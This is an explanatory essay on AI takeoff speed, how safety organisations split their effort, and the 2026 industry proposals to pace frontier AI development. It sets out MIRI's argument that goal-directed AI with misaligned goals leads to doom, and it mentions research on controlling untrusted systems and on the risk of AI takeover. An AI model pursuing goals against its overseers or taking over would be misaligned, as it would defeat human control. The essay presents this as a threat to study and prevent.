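*MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* reduces MIRI's case to three steps: people will build better-than-human AI that pursues goals by itself, its goals won't match ours closely enough, and doom of some sort follows. On this reading the pace of takeoff doesn't matter, which explains why evidence for a slow takeoff has changed MIRI's views so little. Someone who wants to change MIRI's mind should therefore argue about the second step.

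### What organisations do about it

MIRI thinks alignment is very hard at any speed, and it now asks for a halt. *The Problem* advises against building superintelligence at least until scientists agree that people can do so without destroying themselves. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, similarly calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

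Forethought expects rapid change but thinks alignment has a reasonable chance of success, so it studies what else could go wrong. It still cares about speed. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill wrote that having the option to slow AI down later would be extremely valuable. Redwood Research works on keeping untrusted systems under control, which makes most sense if systems near human level exist for a while. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, has mostly worked on theory, such as formal ways to explain what a neural network is doing. Its work would matter most if alignment needs new ideas and there is time to find them.

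Anthropic's position depends on how hard it believes it is to make AI safe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the right choices can make AI's risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz calls this view the operational excellence theory of alignment and mainly objects that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. If the theory is true, well-run companies need only a moderate amount of extra time, but if it is false, they are speeding up a race they can't make safe.

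These beliefs don't translate neatly into headcounts. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the size of the field, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on policy and other non-technical work. One would expect a nearly even split from a field that disagrees about the bottleneck, although nobody planned it. The disagreement goes back to at least 2021, when Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed safety and governance researchers. They found no consensus on which route to catastrophe was most likely, and most respondents were very unsure of their own answers.

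Funders face slightly different constraints from researchers. If takeoff comes soon, experienced researchers are scarce and new projects can't grow fast enough to use tens of billions of dollars. If it comes later, funders have time to found organisations and train staff, and they might eventually pay for large numbers of AI systems to do research, which are far easier to obtain than human researchers. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has supported both technical and policy work, which makes sense for a funder with too much money to spend in one area.

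### Dividing effort without knowing the speed

The earlier model's invented fast and slow cases can also show how likely a person must think a fast takeoff is before alignment becomes the best place to put effort. Alignment was the weakest condition in the fast case and the strongest in the slow one.

Suppose that a year of work can either raise alignment by 0.1 or improve one other condition, by 0.05 in the fast case (where it can't rise any further) and by 0.1 in the slow case. Let p be the chance of the fast case. In percentage points, the expected gains in the chance of success are

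alignment: 8.6p + 0.6(1 − p)

one other condition: 1.4p + 1.1(1 − p)

Alignment work and the alternative are equally valuable when the probability of a fast takeoff is about 6.5 per cent. Above that, alignment work is more valuable because it would do so much good if takeoff were fast. Even someone who is 90 per cent sure of a slow takeoff should therefore work on alignment.

That conclusion assumes that a year of work achieves as much in a fast takeoff as in a slow one. A fast takeoff leaves less time and fewer attempts, so a year of work might raise alignment by only 0.01.

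| Chance of the fast case | Gain from alignment work | Gain if the work achieves a tenth as much in the fast case | Gain from one other condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 6.5% | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 4.6 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 8.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

With the smaller step, working on the other conditions is better however likely a fast takeoff is. At even odds of a fast takeoff, alignment research becomes the better choice once the step exceeds about 0.02. So two people who agree about takeoff speed can reasonably choose different work if one thinks a year of alignment research achieves five times as much as the other does.

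MIRI's turn to policy fits this calculation. It expects the step to be tiny, and it hopes that extra time would enlarge it.

The calculation covers only the next year of work, so it doesn't show how a whole field should divide its effort. As more researchers take up alignment, the easy projects run out and each extra person achieves less, until another condition becomes the better choice. The best choice also depends on a person's skills. An experienced diplomat who retrains as a machine learning researcher might achieve a tenth of a specialist's progress, the same reduction that reversed the result in the table.

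### Working on the worlds where effort counts most

Some people go further and plan only for the futures in which they could make the most difference. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of a slow takeoff and a 20 per cent chance of a fast one. One strategy has a 50 per cent chance of success in a slow takeoff and none in a fast one, while another has a 5 per cent chance in either. The first gives a 40 per cent chance of success overall and the second gives 5 per cent, so it makes sense to choose the first, even though it would fail in a fast takeoff.

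The same reasoning can favour preparing for an early and fast takeoff. People now working on AI safety know many staff at the leading companies, few others are working on the problem, and nobody else will have time to reduce a risk that arises soon. But more resources would be available for a later takeoff. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field, has grown by roughly 10 to 25 per cent a year. Eight more years at that rate would make it two to six times as large.

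Where effort should go also depends on how good the future would be if AI didn't take over. Two researchers made a rough estimate of this for full automation of AI research in 2027, 2035 and 2045, using inputs they call guesses. Both rated 2035 best, because they thought an early date would make it easier to seize power and a late one would give China more influence. One researcher's figures made the 2035 future about 30 per cent more valuable than the 2027 one, and the other's made it about 50 per cent more valuable. If the two dates are equally likely, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore prefer to work on the 2027 case only if they could cut the risk there by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points. The researchers concluded that experts who can act immediately should plan for an early date and funders for something closer to 2035.

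Critics of this reasoning say that people don't get to choose their world, and that if surviving is hard, it is better to face the hard problem than to plan for an easier one. The calculation already counts the chance that the easier world isn't real, so the objection is wrong about the arithmetic, but it is still a useful warning about habits. Someone who assumes a slow takeoff, then cooperative governments, then easy alignment, each because work seems hopeless otherwise, ends up planning for a world that has perhaps a one-in-eight chance of existing.

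Pessimists can make the opposite mistake. In the debate over *The Problem*, one participant said that even a 15 per cent chance that alignment needs many years of philosophical work would make an indefinite pause "basically necessary". His own estimate was about 60 per cent. The reply was that someone who believes the 15 per cent figure may do more good by working on the other 85 per cent of cases. Given the stakes, a pause might well be wise at 15 per cent, but that wouldn't make it necessary.

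### Starting early in order to go slowly

People can try to change takeoff speed as well as predict it, and OpenAI once defended rapid progress on those grounds. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was an early start and a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the strongest case for this view without fully endorsing it.

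The case for starting takeoff early has four parts. A slow takeoff is safer, because it gives people time to respond and lets them use each generation of AI to help align the next. An early start makes a slow takeoff more likely, because only a few Western companies lead the field and could agree to go carefully, and because a new method would have fewer spare chips to suddenly use. Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers can experiment on powerful systems. Finally, people can get through such a takeoff safely.

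A commenter objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. Companies can hurry the start, but the technology mostly determines what happens afterwards. The argument about spare chips is also weaker if the company making that argument is buying as many chips as it can.

Another commenter guessed that better algorithms contribute about as much to progress as better hardware. If so, a six-month pause in AI research would gain six months now but lose about three during takeoff, because hardware would keep improving during the pause and progress would be faster when research resumed. The pause is then worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is worth more than two months now. One reader thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research, in which case the pause gains six months and loses the equivalent of thirty.

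By late 2026, takeoff had started early, but it looked less likely to be slow than before. The hope that the leading companies could coordinate has held up better than critics might have expected, at least judging by what those companies say. The idea that time late in AI development is worth more than time early on now supports slowing down. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, whereas they can learn a lot from today's models. Christiano also calls for slowing down now.

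### Pacing the frontier

Cotra's forecasts explain why people who expect a fast takeoff want so much to slow AI down. In Planned Obsolescence, she supports slowing it down if that gives us a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before we have to deal with the technology of 2200. Someone who expects AI to add half a percentage point to economic growth would see nothing to gain from the delay.

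In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns ‘self-improving AI’ could arrive sooner than expected*. A month later more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for help in building the tools for a slowdown, in case one becomes necessary. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

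Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* prints the letter's text and a count of signatures made on the day it appeared. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The shares are low partly because most employees don't do research, but the companies differ widely.

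Soares thought the statement was decent by the standards of 2024 but too mild. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or the replacement of humanity, and he doubted that security measures would achieve anything once AI was really improving itself. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists complaints from the other side that the companies wanted rules that would favour them, were naive about China, and were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

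The standard answer to the last complaint is that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this view alongside growing agreement that a slowdown may soon be needed. A year earlier, Karnofsky rejected the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the industry. Both may be right, since he was writing before the summer that changed many people's minds.

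Amodei's September essay turned the request into a plan. Companies would first let independent evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, so that any later promise could be checked. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally those countries would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that the only thing Anthropic promised to do alone was to let outsiders monitor it. Everything that would slow it down depended on others, including an exemption from competition law so that rivals could discuss their plans.

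The governments were less willing than the companies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the proposal, but President Trump rejected a slowdown. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. That suspicion has some basis. Amodei also wants tighter limits on selling chips to China so that a slowdown doesn't cost the United States its lead, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and that aim makes an agreement hard to reach.

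At the end of November Anthropic slowed down a little on its own. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and that it will wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors, though Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days.

The difference between those periods could decide whether a takeoff is fast or slow. In the earlier example with an r of 1.5, software doubles ten times in a little over four months. If each doubling needs a new model and research stops during every wait, a 14-day wait would stretch the ten doublings to about nine months, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would stretch them to between two and nearly three years. These are upper estimates, because staff and older models would keep working. The rule's advantage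 is that it hardly affects today's pace and takes hold just as the doublings become short.

Competition probably explains the shorter period. The leading model has lately stayed ahead for about seven weeks, so a company that waited 60 days while its rivals did not could expect to fall behind, but one that waits 14 days may not. A law that bound every American company would remove that problem within the United States, and Amodei now proposes one whose five principles include limits on self-improvement. He still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the strongest AI first.

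Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts that it will bind anyone. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little, and the evaluators already inside the laboratories don't have the full access that the companies promised. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every country joined it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz also relays a list by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that includes the company's heavy spending on speeding up AI research and its decision to drop an earlier promise to slow or stop alone if it couldn't show that its models were safe. In reply, Amodei lists costly choices in the other direction, such as delaying the release of Mythos.
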